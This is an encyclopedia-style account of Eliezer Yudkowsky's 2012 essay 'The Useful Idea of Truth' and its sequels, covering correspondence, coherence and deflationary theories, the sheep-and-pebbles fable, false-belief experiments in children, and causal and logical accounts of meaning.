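# "The Useful Idea of Truth": Eliezer Yudkowsky's introduction to the correspondence theory

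## Background: theories of truth and Yudkowsky's essays before 2012

*The Useful Idea of Truth* is an essay on what it means for a belief to be true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher, posted it in early October 2012 on LessWrong, a forum about human reasoning that grew around his earlier essays. He defends a version of the correspondence theory, the old view that a belief is true when it matches how things are. He wrote the essay for beginners and included cartoons and several puzzles for the reader.

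"The Useful Idea of Truth" begins a "sequence", LessWrong's word for a series of essays, titled "Highly Advanced Epistemology 101 for Beginners" (epistemology is the theory of knowledge). In an opening note, Yudkowsky explains that the sequence is meant to prepare readers for another on open problems in Friendly AI, his name for artificial intelligence that would reliably act for humanity's good. He concedes that experienced readers may find the post elementary and that philosophers may find it conventional, but he wrote it because the world at large does not know the material and a compact explanation is useful. Two sequels followed on 6 October, and by 12 October the series had reached Yudkowsky's *Causal Diagrams and Causal Models* (2012). The index page, LessWrong's *Highly Advanced Epistemology 101 For Beginners*, lists sixteen posts, running from truth through causality and mathematics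 to reductionism and morality.

In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky said he took the correspondence theory, the logician Alfred Tarski's work on truth and the philosophers' notion of possible worlds to be standard. He had not seen the practical moral he draws in the literature. It is that causal processes produce the match between beliefs and the world, so anyone who wants accurate beliefs has to go and look, and no interest group is exempt. Several rival theories still have able defenders, and his evidence that philosophy has settled on correspondence was thin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists that theory first, which he usually takes as a sign that a problem is solved.

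### Four accounts of "it is raining"

Yudkowsky uses "belief" to mean a state of somebody's brain that represents the world as being a certain way. A belief's truth-condition is the ways reality could be that would make it true. If Jane believes that it is raining, her belief is true if any rain, light or heavy, is falling at the place and time she has in mind. If Fred believes the same thing, there are two beliefs in two brains, but they share a truth-condition. Yudkowsky calls what they share a proposition, abstracted into a sentence that one can imagine being true even if nobody believed it. This definition works well enough for beliefs about the weather, but many philosophers distinguish propositions more finely, because "2 + 2 = 4" and "3 + 3 = 6" are true under exactly the same conditions (all of them) and still seem to be different claims.

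People who agree about when Jane's belief is true can still disagree about what its truth consists in. According to the correspondence theory, truth is a relation between a sentence and the world. "It is raining" is true because it represents water as falling from the sky, and water is falling, independently of the sentence and the speaker. Anyone who holds this theory has to explain the relation, since a string of English words doesn't resemble rain.

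Coherence theorists hold that a person's belief is true if it belongs to a comprehensive body of beliefs that fit together. "It is raining" is true if it fits with beliefs about the drumming on the roof, the forecast and the wet dog at the door. The standing objection is that a careful liar's story is also coherent, and that two stories can each be coherent yet contradict each other.

The pragmatic theory is a family of views that go back to the American philosophers Charles Sanders Peirce and William James. On a view like James's, "it is raining" is true if the belief works out in practice, for instance by getting Jane to take an umbrella she turns out to need. A follower of Peirce would say it is true if people who kept investigating would eventually agree on it.

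Deflationists think there is much less to explain about truth. In their view, to call "it is raining" true is just to say that it is raining, and truth has no underlying nature like the one chemists found in gold. The word is useful because it lets people endorse claims they cannot repeat or would rather not, as in "everything the forecaster said was true". One version of this view is called minimalism.

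Deflationists often base their case on the T-schema, a pattern that comes from Tarski: the sentence "X" is true if and only if X. For example, the sentence "it is raining" is true if and only if it is raining. The quoted words refer to a sentence and the unquoted words describe the weather, so the statement is not as empty as the repetition makes it look. This is clearer with a German sentence: "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining, which someone could easily not know. Correspondence theorists and most of their opponents also accept every instance of the schema, so it cannot settle the dispute between them by itself. Tarski's own definition of truth goes beyond the schema and is more technical.

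Verificationism often comes up in discussions of truth, though it is a doctrine about meaning. It holds that a statement is meaningful only if its truth would make a difference to possible experience, except for statements that are true by logic or definition. The logical positivists made the idea famous in the 1920s and 1930s. "It is raining" meets this standard because a person who steps outside will either get wet or stay dry. "An undetectable spirit is sending the rain" does not, because nobody's experience would differ either way, so a verificationist would call it meaningless rather than false. Yudkowsky thinks that asking for a difference in experience is good practice but a bad definition of meaning, for reasons he gives late in the post.

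### Pebbles and sheep

Yudkowsky calls belief the map and reality the territory. The slogan "the map is not the territory" comes from Alfred Korzybski, a Polish-American scientist and philosopher, who introduced it in a 1931 paper and reprinted the paper in his book *Science and Sanity* (1933). Korzybski added that a correct map is useful because its structure is similar to the territory's.

Yudkowsky had already written a comic fable, "The Simple Truth", about how a map gets its structure when it is made of quite different material from the territory. His stated aim was to restore a naive view of truth. The narrator is a shepherd in an age before arithmetic. Every night he must get his sheep into the fold, because wolves kill any that stay out, and he can tell whether one is still in the pasture only by searching. The search takes hours and usually finds nothing. When he gives up early,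 he finds a dead sheep about one morning in ten, and neither divination sticks nor attempts at clairvoyance improve on that rate.

Then he nails a bucket up beside the gate. Each time a sheep goes out he drops in a pebble, and each time one comes back he takes a pebble out. When the bucket is empty he goes to bed.

The method works because the number of pebbles in the bucket always equals the number of sheep outside the fold. Both are zero at dawn. Each departing sheep raises both by one and each returning sheep lowers both by one, so they stay equal in whatever order the sheep come and go. The bucket is therefore empty exactly when no sheep are outside, and the shepherd can look in it to tell whether any are still out, without being able to count.

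His early failures fit the same account. Once he started the day with pebbles already in the bucket, and once he idly tossed in a few extra. Either way, *p* − *s* stayed at some number above zero, so pebbles remained after the last sheep was home and he spent hours looking for sheep that did not exist. The opposite error is worse, because if a sheep slips out uncounted, the bucket is empty while one sheep is still in the field, and the wolves find it. This nearly happens when the apprentice, Autrey, misses a sheep going by because he is making a speech about the solemnity of dropping pebbles.

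A visiting official named Mark misunderstands all of this. He fills his own bucket to a level he likes and claims that it is as good as the shepherd's. He has several more buckets, all filled to the same level, and refuses to add the shepherd's because it would make the set less coherent. Yudkowsky is mocking the coherence theory here, since Mark's buckets agree with one another but have no connection to the sheep. Mark also hopes that adding pebbles will make extra sheep come home, but the pebbles are useful only if the sheep influence them, not the other way around. The shepherd has tested a similar idea by hiding dollar bills under a blanket one at a time and setting aside a paperclip for each. When he added an extra paperclip and reversed the procedure, he had a paperclip left over but no extra dollar.

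The material used in the pebble-and-bucket system hardly matters. The shepherd gives Mark a pebble from the bucket and replaces it with one from the ground without affecting the count. Later he throws a pebble away, declares Mark's closed hand, with its one pebble, to be part of the bucket, and expects the system to go on working. He is also building a cloth flap that each passing sheep will push aside, releasing a pebble from a reservoir, so that nobody has to attend the gate. A commenter on *The Useful Idea of Truth* took the fable's point to be that truth belongs to any system successfully "entangled" with another, and that brains are only one case. Two systems are entangled when cause and effect make the state of one depend on the state of the other. The pebble level can therefore be an accurate or inaccurate count of the sheep even if nobody has any beliefs about them.

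The flap raises a difficulty that Yudkowsky's shepherd passes over quickly. Suppose a goat wanders through and a pebble drops. The bucket now seems wrong about the number of sheep. But goats push the cloth aside as reliably as sheep do, so going by causes alone, one could equally say that the bucket is right about the number of sheep-or-goats. Philosophers of mind call this the disjunction problem, and it troubles any attempt to explain representation by cause and effect alone. Mark raises a similar question when he asks exactly when a pebble becomes "magic". The shepherd gets flustered and replies that the system exists to keep track of sheep. That is a sensible answer, but it appeals to a purpose as well as a cause. The shepherd supplies the bucket's purpose, and the fable hints that natural selection does the same for eyes and brains, since the flap comes from a firm called Natural Selections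 and an Inspector Darwin audits the flock.

### Beliefs and expected experience

People hold thousands of beliefs, many of which never face a quick practical test. In the summer of 2007, Yudkowsky proposed a way to tell which beliefs affect what a person expects to experience. *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* opens with the old question of whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if no one hears it. One person says yes, because the air vibrates, and another says no, because no brain processes any sound.

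Yudkowsky imagines the pair going into the forest. Both expect to find the tree lying in the same direction. If they had left a recorder by the trunk, they would expect the same playback, and if they had connected any brain in the world to an electroencephalograph (a device that records electrical activity in the brain), they would expect the same trace. Their maps do not differ in any sensory detail, so they are arguing about how to use the word "sound". Their statements "the air vibrated" and "no brain processed a sound" are still meaningful, and both are true. The test shows that their disagreement has no factual content, which is a weaker result than showing that a statement has no meaning.

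Yudkowsky therefore recommends asking what a belief leads one to expect or, better, what it rules out. Phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought was responsible for fire, does badly on this test because its believers fitted it to each observation afterwards and never learned from it what to expect next. Yudkowsky also invents a student whose professor teaches that the novelist Wulky Wilkinsen is "retropositional", as one can tell from his "alienated resublimation". All anybody can say about either term is that it goes with the other, so the student can pass the exam and still expect nothing in particular from the novels. Yudkowsky calls such beliefs "floating" because they connect only to one another, and he suggests discarding them.

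This comes close to verificationism, but Yudkowsky stops short of it. He warns against treating expectations of sensory experience as the only legitimate beliefs, because the world contains much that nobody senses directly, such as atoms. People infer even the floor from the light it reflects. His example is a bowling ball dropped from a tall building beside a clock. Neither "gravity is 9.8 metres per second per second" nor "this building is about 120 metres tall" is an expectation of a sight or sound, but together they imply a fall of √(2 × 120 / 9.8), or roughly five seconds. If the second hand is at the 12 when the ball leaves the roof, someone who holds both beliefs should expect to hear the crash when the hand reaches the 1. Beliefs about unseen things meet his requirement by jointly predicting experiences. The essay does not settle what to say about a belief that concerns something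 real but could never predict anything, even combined with other beliefs.

### Carrico's challenge

A reader who accepts all this advice may wonder what the word "true" is for. The epigraphs of *The Useful Idea of Truth* raise that doubt. In one, the journalist Danielle Egan recalls a teacher who failed her paper on existentialism after underlining "true" and "truth" about twenty times, with a question mark beside each. In another, which the post sets out to answer, Dale Carrico, a rhetorician and critic of transhumanism, says he can make sense of calling a hypothesis elegant, falsifiable, or compatible with what people have observed. Calling it true sounds to him like going from saying you believe something to "saying you really really believe something".

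The exchange seems to survive only in Yudkowsky's report, and no text by Carrico containing the remark has been found. Mark, a character in "The Simple Truth", says the same sentences, so they may be Carrico's own words, which Yudkowsky gave to Mark, or Yudkowsky's tidied version of what he heard, but the argument is the same either way.

This is a better puzzle than Mark's other efforts. Each term that Carrico accepts stands for something a person can check separately. One judges elegance by looking at the hypothesis, falsifiability by working out what it forbids, and compatibility by going through the observations so far. But Jane checks whether it is *true* that it is raining the same way she checks whether it is raining, by putting a hand out of the window, so "true" doesn't describe the result of any further test. A deflationist would agree with much of this but reject the part about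 emphasis, since a person can say "whatever she told you is true" unemphatically and without knowing what she said.

Mark goes further than Carrico. He argues that whatever anyone says about reality is one more belief, so there is no reality, only beliefs. The shepherd replies that people can eat only with their mouths, so by the same reasoning there is no food, only mouths. The joke shows that Mark's inference fails, but it doesn't answer Carrico's question, because a person can be sure that there is a world and still not see what "true" adds to talk about it. Yudkowsky answered Carrico that his own beliefs determine what he predicts, while only reality determines what happens, and the argument of the post starts from that difference.

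## October 2012: what truth is and why the word is useful

Yudkowsky begins his argument in *The Useful Idea of Truth* with an experiment on small children, who have to learn that a person's belief can differ from reality.

### The marble in the basket

In the Sally-Anne task, a child watches Sally hide a marble in a covered basket while Anne looks on. Sally leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a lidded box. Then Anne leaves, Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket. According to Yudkowsky, three-year-olds track only the marble's real location, while four-year-olds also track where Sally thinks it is and can notice when the two conflict.

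Yudkowsky credits the task to *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985), in which the three London psychologists tested whether autistic children can attribute beliefs to other people. They acted out the scene with dolls for 20 autistic children (average age almost twelve), 14 children with Down's syndrome (about eleven) and 27 other children (about four and a half). Every child correctly identified where the marble really was and where it had been at the start, so nobody failed through losing track of it. On the question about Sally, 23 of the 27 other children (85%) and 12 of the 14 with Down's syndrome (86%) passed, but only 4 of the 20 autistic children did. The remaining 16 all pointed to the marble's real location.

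That experiment could not show when children normally learn this, since most of the comparison group had already turned four. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) provides better evidence on age, pooling 178 studies of false-belief tasks. Children aged two and a half gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time. They were right half the time at three years and eight months, and about 75% of the time a year later. These figures imply a success rate of about 59% on a child's fourth birthday. Yudkowsky writes that children under four say "box" and children over four say "basket", but the change is gradual.

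The timing also varies with the country and the task. Australian children's odds of success were 2.27 times those of American children of the same age, a lead of about nine months of development. Telling children that somebody had moved the object as a trick nearly doubled their odds.

Children up to about three years and five months old do worse than chance, which supports Yudkowsky better than a sharp age cutoff would. Children who were merely confused would guess and be right half the time, but these children reliably name the place where the object really is, as one would expect if they were answering from a single model of the world.

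### Truth-conditions as sets of worlds

Sally's belief is a pattern in about three pounds of brain tissue, and the marble is a small plastic sphere. Yudkowsky connects the two through the belief's truth-condition, which he pictures as a region in the space of all the ways reality could be. The belief is true if reality falls inside that region and false otherwise.

Suppose the marble can only be in the basket, in the box or in Sally's pocket, and ignore everything else. That leaves three possible worlds. Sally believes the marble is in the basket, so the truth-condition of her belief, the set of worlds that would make it true, contains only the basket world. Before Anne touches the marble, the actual world is the basket world and the belief is true. After Anne moves the marble to the box, the actual world is the box world and the belief is false, although nothing in Sally's head has changed.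 If *T* is a belief's truth-condition and *a* is the actual world, the belief is true exactly when *a* ∈ *T*.

Suppose Fred believes only that the marble isn't in Sally's pocket. His truth-condition contains the basket world and the box world, so his belief is true whichever of the two Anne puts the marble in, but it is less useful for finding the marble. If Fred then learns that the marble isn't in the basket, only the box world satisfies both beliefs. A belief whose truth-condition contained all three worlds could never be false, but it wouldn't help him find the marble.

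Yudkowsky regards other possible worlds as imaginary constructs, useful for describing what a person doesn't know. Some philosophers hold that these worlds are as real as this one, but his definition of truth needs only one real world and a way of saying which alternatives would have made a belief true.

### A map of a map

The definition specifies what would make Sally's belief true, but someone still has to judge whether it is. Anne can't compare Sally's belief with the marble's location directly, so she compares her belief about what Sally believes with her own belief about where the marble is. In Yudkowsky's terms, she compares her map of Sally's map with her map of the territory, and both maps are in her head. If the experimenter has secretly put the marble back in the basket, Anne will call Sally's belief false when it is true, and her judgement will feel the same to her as a correct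 one.

People judge their own beliefs the same way, using a map of their own map instead of a map of Sally's map. Yudkowsky thinks people are usually right about what they believe, so "I believe the sky is blue, and that's true" normally conveys no more than "the sky is blue".

Children seem to have to learn even this kind of self-knowledge, at least about their past beliefs. In another false-belief task, a child finds candles in a crayon box and then has to say what she thought was in it before she looked. Wellman and colleagues found young children about as bad at reporting their own earlier mistake as at predicting someone else's. Sobel (2023), in *Growing out of your own mind*, combined 91 papers and datasets and separately analysed results from more than 1,200 children. He found that three-year-olds did better on their own former belief than on another person's, while older children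 did the reverse. Yudkowsky's claim is about present beliefs, which these tasks don't test.

If people judge truth only by comparing two things inside their own heads, Anne's verdict on Sally may look like just a preference for her own opinion. Carrico had complained that "true" merely adds emphasis, whereas the worry here is that people use it to claim authority over others. In his first meditation, Yudkowsky asks whether the postmodernists are therefore right that talk of truth just asserts the privilege of one's own beliefs, given that nothing outside anyone's head can compare a belief with reality.

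He asks readers to answer before they go on. He says research shows that people remember a solution better if they have first tried to find it themselves, even if they failed. Psychologists call this the pretesting effect, and they find that it mainly helps people remember the points the questions covered and does much less for the rest of a lesson. That suits these puzzles, which ask about exactly what comes next. His other reason comes from Michael Vassar, a former president of his research institute, who thought that LessWrong posts often sound obvious in retrospect, so readers can't tell what they have learned. Readers who have already whispered an answer, or at least moved their lips, can compare it with Yudkowsky's.

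### Predictions and results

Yudkowsky gives the same answer he gave Carrico. A man who firmly believes he can fly may step off a cliff expecting to be safe. His belief explains why he steps off and what he expects, but it can't hold him up. Because people's expectations sometimes conflict with what they then experience, Yudkowsky wants different names for the things that determine predictions, which he calls "beliefs", and the thing that determines results, which he calls "reality".

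This is a good reply to anyone who thinks there are only beliefs, but it doesn't let Anne compare her beliefs with reality directly. A commenter on *The Useful Idea of Truth* pointed out that a postmodernist could say results are only beliefs too, since people learn of a result by forming another belief. A second commenter imagined a cult whose members watch a friend jump and see him fly. A 2015 critique later developed the idea that we can only compare models with other models.

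Yudkowsky can concede that seeing a result means acquiring a belief, because his argument depends on where that belief comes from. The jumper expected to be safe, so if he is surprised to find himself falling, something other than that expectation caused the experience. The cult is a harder case, because its members may never be surprised in the same way. But they will still have to explain why their friend doesn't come home for supper, and each explanation will lead to further expectations that can fail. None of this proves that the world is as it appears. A sceptic could suppose that a simulation produces all the surprises, but even then something other than the jumper's beliefs would determine his results.

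### The untied shoelace

Reality can affect a belief without anybody comparing the two from outside. Yudkowsky shows how by describing what happens when a person notices that their shoelace is untied.

Sunlight hits the untied shoelace, which absorbs some of it and re-emits it. A little enters the eye through the pupil and strikes a molecule called retinal in one of the retina's light-sensitive cells. The molecule twists, the protein bound to it changes shape, and the voltage across the cell shifts. The shift passes through a second cell to a ganglion cell, which sends an impulse towards the brain at between 1 and 100 metres per second if its own voltage crosses a threshold. The signal goes through a relay in the middle of the brain to the visual cortex at the back, which reconstructs a distorted picture of the scene, with far more detail at the centre than at the edges. The temporal lobes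 recognise the untied lace, and the brain changes its map, even if it had expected a tied one.

If the lace had been tied, it would have sent a different pattern of light into the eye, and each later stage would have differed too. The lace therefore influences the belief much as the sheep influenced the shepherd's pebbles. The process ends in neural activity, which the brain can compare with what it already believed. A commenter corrected Yudkowsky by pointing out that the light-sensitive cells don't fire impulses themselves, but his argument works for any mechanism through which the state of the lace reliably affects the state of the brain.

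Such a chain can fail. Bad light or smudged glasses, for example, might make a tied lace look loose. The owner can then bend down and feel the knot, which gives her information about the lace that doesn't depend on the light. She can find and correct mistakes this way without ever getting a view from outside her own head.

Yudkowsky adds that a brain has no reason to resist an update like this "if politics aren't involved". One reader objected that people also refuse to update about love, religion and the risks of drugs. That seems right, so the causal chain explains how a person can come to hold an accurate belief but doesn't guarantee that she will.

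### The unnamed opponents

Yudkowsky attributes the worry about privilege to "some pundits" and, in the meditation, to "the postmodernists". One commenter suspected that this was a straw man and asked him to cite the most respectable people who had said it. The commenter also doubted that any known argument, by a philosopher or a pundit, was answered by pointing out that reality determines experimental results. Another thought many readers would know "postmodernist" only as an insult for a rival tribe, and that mockery might drive undecided readers to the other side.

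The complaint is largely fair. Yudkowsky does quote Friedrich Nietzsche, in an epigraph that calls truth "a movable host of metaphors", but he never discusses Nietzsche's reasons. He explains why one crude form of relativism fails but doesn't say whether any serious philosopher holds it.

It is also unclear how much the correspondence theory has to do with quarrels over privilege. In *Truth in the Culture War* (2019), the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright disagreed with fellow philosopher Peter Boghossian's claim that one side in America's cultural disputes had given up the theory. Bright separates what it is for a claim to be true from how anyone could know it. If somebody says that a bucket holds nine rocks, the rocks and the bucket settle whether the claim is true. Moving the bucket to a distant planet would make the claim much harder to check, but it wouldn't change what would make the claim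 true.

Bright applies this to people who say that members of oppressed groups can know things that others can't. On his reading, they are claiming better access to certain facts, and a correspondence theorist can agree that there are such facts. Anne likewise knows where the marble is because she was in the room, and she needs no special theory of truth to say so. Bright leans towards a deflationary theory and suspects that the correspondence theory is a distraction in these disputes.

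Bright's distinction helps to sort out the first meditation, though he wasn't writing about Yudkowsky. The man on the cliff shows that believing something doesn't make it true. The remaining complaint, that powerful people get their beliefs accepted too easily, is mostly about knowledge and trust. The shoelace is more relevant to that complaint, because it suggests asking a powerful person who calls a belief true how the facts reached them.

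### An AI with nobody to argue with

Having separate words for beliefs and reality doesn't show that anyone needs a third word, "truth", for the match between them. The T-schema even seems to make that word unnecessary. Instead of "Jane believes the sky is blue, and that's true", one can say "Jane believes 'the sky is blue'; also, the sky is blue", which gives the same information about both Jane and the sky.

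To test the idea, Yudkowsky imagines an artificial intelligence that works alone and is designed to talk about beliefs and realities but never about truth. His second meditation asks whether such an AI would benefit from an abstract notion of truth. The answer also bears on the first meditation, because an AI that never meets anyone can't use the concept to claim authority over others. If it still benefits, truth is useful for more than winning arguments. Yudkowsky later added a note for modern readers explaining that this AI is not a large language model and that the example dates from a time when people occasionally designed AIs, before training by gradient descent took over.

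The AI is 98% sure that the day is clear, and so that the sky is blue. It also expects its optical sensor to show blue on 99.9% of clear days. If we assume that the sensor never shows blue at any other time, the AI should expect to see blue with probability 0.98 × 0.999, or about 97.9%. The AI keeps this prediction about the sensor separate from its belief about the sky.

Unknown to the AI, somebody has shipped its computer to another continent, where it is night. It looks out of the window and sees black. That could happen in two ways:

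- It is a clear day and the sensor has failed, with probability 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.00098.
- It isn't a clear day, with probability 0.02.

The new probability of a clear day is the first figure divided by the sum of the two, 0.00098 / 0.02098, or about 4.7%. The AI's odds have gone from 49 to 1 in favour of a clear day to about 20 to 1 against. It stores the new figure and understands that it was wrong before. It also knows that writing a different number into its memory won't change the sky or what the sensor detects. It does all this without using the word "true".

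So the AI can correct a particular mistake without the concept of truth. Yudkowsky answers that it needs the concept to think about such corrections in general, and he gives three examples. First, in any city, someone with an accurate map is more likely to reach the airport on time. Second, nobody can make an accurate city map by imagining the streets from a living room, so a mapmaker has to go outside and look. Third, true beliefs are more likely than false ones to lead to correct predictions, so if the AI puts more confidence in hypotheses that predict well, its picture of the world should become truer over time.

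By the AI's own figures, looking in that last example makes its belief more likely to be true but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the AI is 98% sure of a clear day on 10,000 occasions, its confidence is well calibrated, and it looks out of the window each time. On about 200 of those occasions the day isn't clear, and looking corrects the mistake. On about 10 the day is clear but the sensor fails, and looking replaces a true belief with a false one. Looking therefore helps about twenty times as often as it misleads.

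This fact about how often beliefs are true is useful when choosing between ways of forming beliefs. The AI could list the cases separately, such as believing it was day when it was day, or believing it was day when it was night. But the list would have to cover every subject the AI might form a belief about, including ones it hasn't thought of yet. A commenter did restate such rules without the word "true", and deflationists have pressed the question of whether that also eliminates the concept.

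Yudkowsky compares the concept of truth with that of sitting. Cats sit on chairs without having the concept, but a person can use the concept to design a better chair. Similarly, animals could look at a dark sky, be surprised and change their minds long before there were words. In his view, only humans go on to ask which ways of thinking are better at producing true beliefs.

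## October to December 2012: which statements can be true or false

A belief about the sky has a truth-condition, so looking out of the window can correct it. In the second half of *The Useful Idea of Truth*, Yudkowsky warns that people also accept sentences with no truth-condition, and that these can feel just as true. People judge their own beliefs by comparing their map of their map with their map of the territory, and a sentence with no truth-condition will match perfectly if it is on both.

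### Post-utopian authors

In Yudkowsky's example, a literature professor tells students that the writers Carol, Danny and Elaine are "post-utopians", as shown by the "colonial alienation" in their writing. Most students will associate the label with the three names. When asked on a test to name a post-utopian author, they write "Elaine" and get the mark. If a student writes that Elaine is not a post-utopian, the professor marks the answer wrong. The T-schema doesn't help, because it says only that "Elaine is a post-utopian" is true if she is one and false if she isn't, and one can say that without knowing what the word means.

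"Post-utopian" and "colonial alienation" are connected only to each other, like the two invented terms in Yudkowsky's 2007 essay. He adds that people get no internal warning when they acquire a floating belief like this. The professor may have memorised the phrases for his own professor, and the only person who ever meant anything by them may be dead.

The professor's belief about Elaine still has effects, since a student who denies it loses a mark. But the student would lose that mark even if there were no such thing as post-utopianism. A fact about Elaine would have to show up somewhere other than the grading, such as in her novels. Yudkowsky notes that people can even fight over empty words. A group that shouts "Mun!" can start a battle with a group that shouts "Fleem!" just because they shouted different things.

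Many readers thought "post-utopian" was a bad example for Yudkowsky to pick. One reader expected a post-utopian's biography to mention an early enthusiasm for utopian ideas, and the books to dwell on why the world can't be perfected. Another worked out the meaning from the word's parts and named Koestler's *Darkness at Noon*, Huxley's *Brave New World* and Nabokov's *Bend Sinister* as examples. A third pointed out that people can recognise dubstep, a kind of electronic dance music, without being able to define it, just as they knew that snow was white before they knew about wavelengths.

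The dubstep reader proposed testing whether English professors agree on which of a set of new short stories are post-utopian. Yudkowsky suggested something similar when a reader asked him whether "Impressionist painter" was meaningless too. He said he had no idea what Impressionism was, but that if a panel of artists mostly agreed about who counted, they were probably reacting to something they could see. After the complaints, he edited the example to allow that professors who independently sorted unfamiliar texts the same way would clearly be detecting something, even if they couldn't say what.

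A label that passes the test has content, but it may not be useful. One commenter imagined a genre called "y-ism", in which the letter y makes up one twenty-sixth of the text. Anybody could sort books by that rule, but they would learn nothing else about the books by doing so.

Yudkowsky stood by his criticism of literary theory. He said that "post-utopian" was a placeholder for real postmodern terms that sound significant but mean nothing. For anyone who doubted that such terms existed, he mentioned Alan Sokal, the physicist who got a deliberately nonsensical paper into a cultural studies journal in 1996. Readers replied that the hoax showed only what one journal would print, and that physics had had similar embarrassments. When Yudkowsky asked for a real literary term known to be meaningless, the suggestions included "anti-ludic", but another reader pointed out that this would mean "against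 playfulness".

Yudkowsky needed at least one real example to support his charge against literary theory, and he didn't give one. His point about rote learning still holds, and the sorting test makes it clearer. If the professor can sort unseen novels and the students can't, the professor has a belief about books, while the students have only a password. One commenter suggested taking the authors' names off the covers, which would leave the students with no basis for sorting. The problem also extends beyond literature, since another reader recognised it in the way they were learning chemistry.

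### The photon and the colony ship

Verificationism offers a general rule for telling such beliefs apart: a statement is meaningful only if its truth makes a difference to possible experience. Yudkowsky tests this rule on a photon fired into the gap between galaxies. The universe is expanding, so the photon eventually crosses the cosmological horizon. It could then never return to Earth, even if a mirror reflected it, so no experiment on Earth could show whether it still exists. Yet Yudkowsky thinks it is true that the photon carries on and false that it blinks out. Blinking out would violate the conservation of energy, and no observed photon behaves that way.

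The question could matter in practice if people had to decide whether to send a colony ship, at nearly the speed of light, to a supercluster beyond the horizon. They would never hear whether it arrived, but they wouldn't send it if they expected it to vanish on the way.

A verificationist could reply that the colonists would notice arriving, and that an observer far enough away might detect the photon. The truth of both claims would then affect what someone could experience, so the examples count only against versions of the rule limited to the speaker's own experience.

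A commenter offered another defence, that people have already tested the claim indirectly by observing photons in general. Those observations support a law on which photons don't decay, and the law covers the distant photon too. But a second commenter pointed out that the same observations fit a law on which photons behave normally up to the horizon and cease to exist beyond it. The two laws predict the same experiences on Earth, so it's unclear how choosing between them differs from deciding whether Carol is a post-utopian. Simplicity favours the first law, because the second adds an exception that no observation requires. That is a good reason to think the photon survives, but it assumes that claims about the distant photon can be true or false.

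Verificationism can also accept meaningless claims. A flat Earth would refute "Elaine is a post-utopian and the Earth is round", so the sentence as a whole makes a difference to experience even if half of it is meaningless. In this example, one can test each half separately. The commenter who thought of it suspected that phlogiston was a harder case, an idea with some bearing on experience and a lot of useless content.

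### Arrangements of atoms

Yudkowsky next tries a rule about the world instead of experience, under which a statement is meaningful if some arrangement of the universe's atoms would make it true or false. "I am in Paris" passes, because moving the speaker's atoms to Paris would make it true. Nobody can say which atoms to move to make Elaine a post-utopian. He recommends trying to imagine the arrangement of atoms for claims like "Suffering builds character", which are much easier to say than to picture.

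As a definition, though, the rule fails on quantum mechanics. No arrangement of atoms would make that theory true, so under the rule it would have been meaningless before anyone tested it. And when physicists discovered that the universe consists of quantum fields, every meaningful statement, including the one about Paris, would have turned out false because there were no atoms to make it true. Rewriting the rule in terms of quantum fields only delays the problem until the next such discovery.

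The post ends with a third meditation, on what rule would limit people to beliefs that can be meaningful without ruling out in advance anything that might be true. Some readers proposed rules that failed for statements of logic or arithmetic. One rule required that some possible evidence could change the belief's probability, but no evidence could change the probability of "if P, then P". Another required that an author could describe one fictional universe where the statement is true and another where it is false, which seems to exclude 2 + 2 = 4.

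### Tracing causes

Yudkowsky gave the first part of his own answer on 12 October, in *The Fabric of Real Things*. He proposes that a universe is a connected fabric of causes and effects, and that a statement can be true or false only if it is about something the speaker could find by tracing causal links, forwards or backwards. The Sun makes plants grow and sends light into the eyes of the person who eats them, so the Sun, the plants and the person all belong to one fabric, whereas "post-utopian" and "colonial alienation" are linked only to each other.

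Under this rule, a claim can be true or false even if nobody can check it. Yudkowsky imagines someone claiming that particles in the centre of the Sun briefly formed a chocolate cake on 22 March 2003. Nobody will ever test that, but the centre of the Sun is part of the fabric, so the claim is false rather than meaningless.

*Causal Reference*, which followed on 20 October, explains how a thought can be about one thing rather than another. A woman goes outside at various hours and finds it either bright and warm or dark and cool. She supposes that something she calls "Sun" causes the difference by switching between two states, 1 and 0. Her thought is about the Sun, and not about an anteater in Venezuela, because tracing the brightness back to its cause leads to the Sun. If the visible Sun has a 95% chance of making things look bright, then "Sun = 1" means that the Sun is visible. The problem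 of the goat at the shepherd's gate remains, since a powerful lamp also makes things bright and warm, and causes alone don't determine whether her "Sun" covers only the Sun or such lamps too.

The colony ship passes the test because people on Earth saw it being built and have observed enough matter to infer that matter doesn't vanish, so they can trace a path to the ship beyond the horizon. They can also trace a path to the photon, but not to post-utopianism.

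To show what the rule excludes, Yudkowsky supposes that the world is a computer simulation. Each time he sneezes, the program changes two hidden variables that each have two possible values, setting one to its second value and the other to its first. Neither variable affects anything else. If he happens to think "some variable goes to 1 when I sneeze", nothing connects his thought to one variable rather than the other, or his "1" to either value, so the thought has nothing definite to match.

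He applies this to epiphenomenalism, the theory that the brain produces consciousness but consciousness has no effect on the brain. Consciousness could then have no influence on what a philosopher says aloud about it, and Yudkowsky concludes that the philosopher's words would be gibberish. But the ship beyond the horizon is also an effect that will never again affect anyone on Earth. A comment under *Causal Reference* explains that the two cases differ because people have observed the physics that produces the ship's later history, but nobody could ever have observed a mechanism that produces experiences without effects.

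Several readers doubted that reality consists of causes and effects. Yudkowsky was using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal diagrams, which help people with limited information predict what an intervention would do. Someone who already knew everything that would ever happen would have no use for them. If causes belong to the map, they are an odd test of what can be in the territory.

### Numbers

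Nobody can trace causes to the number 4, which has no location and affects nothing. In *Logical Pinpointing*, from 2 November, Yudkowsky imagines explaining numbers to a logician who has never heard of them. He begins by saying that 0 is a number and that every number has a successor, so that 1 is the successor of 0, 2 is the successor of 1, and so on. The logician keeps finding structures that fit the description but aren't the numbers, and each calls for another rule:

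- Counting might go 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. To exclude this, he says that 0 is not the successor of any number.
- Counting might go 0, 1, 2 and then back to 1. But then 0 and 2 would have the same successor, so he says that two numbers with the same successor are the same number.
- There might be a second chain of numbers, separate from the one that starts at 0. To exclude it, he says that if 0 has a property, and every number that has it passes it on to its successor, then all numbers have it.

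The last rule works because "reachable by counting up from 0" is a property of that kind. Every number must have it, so there can't be a second chain. The rule is about all properties, so it needs second-order logic. First-order logic generalises only about objects and can't exclude the extra chains. Any two structures that obey all the rules have exactly the same form.

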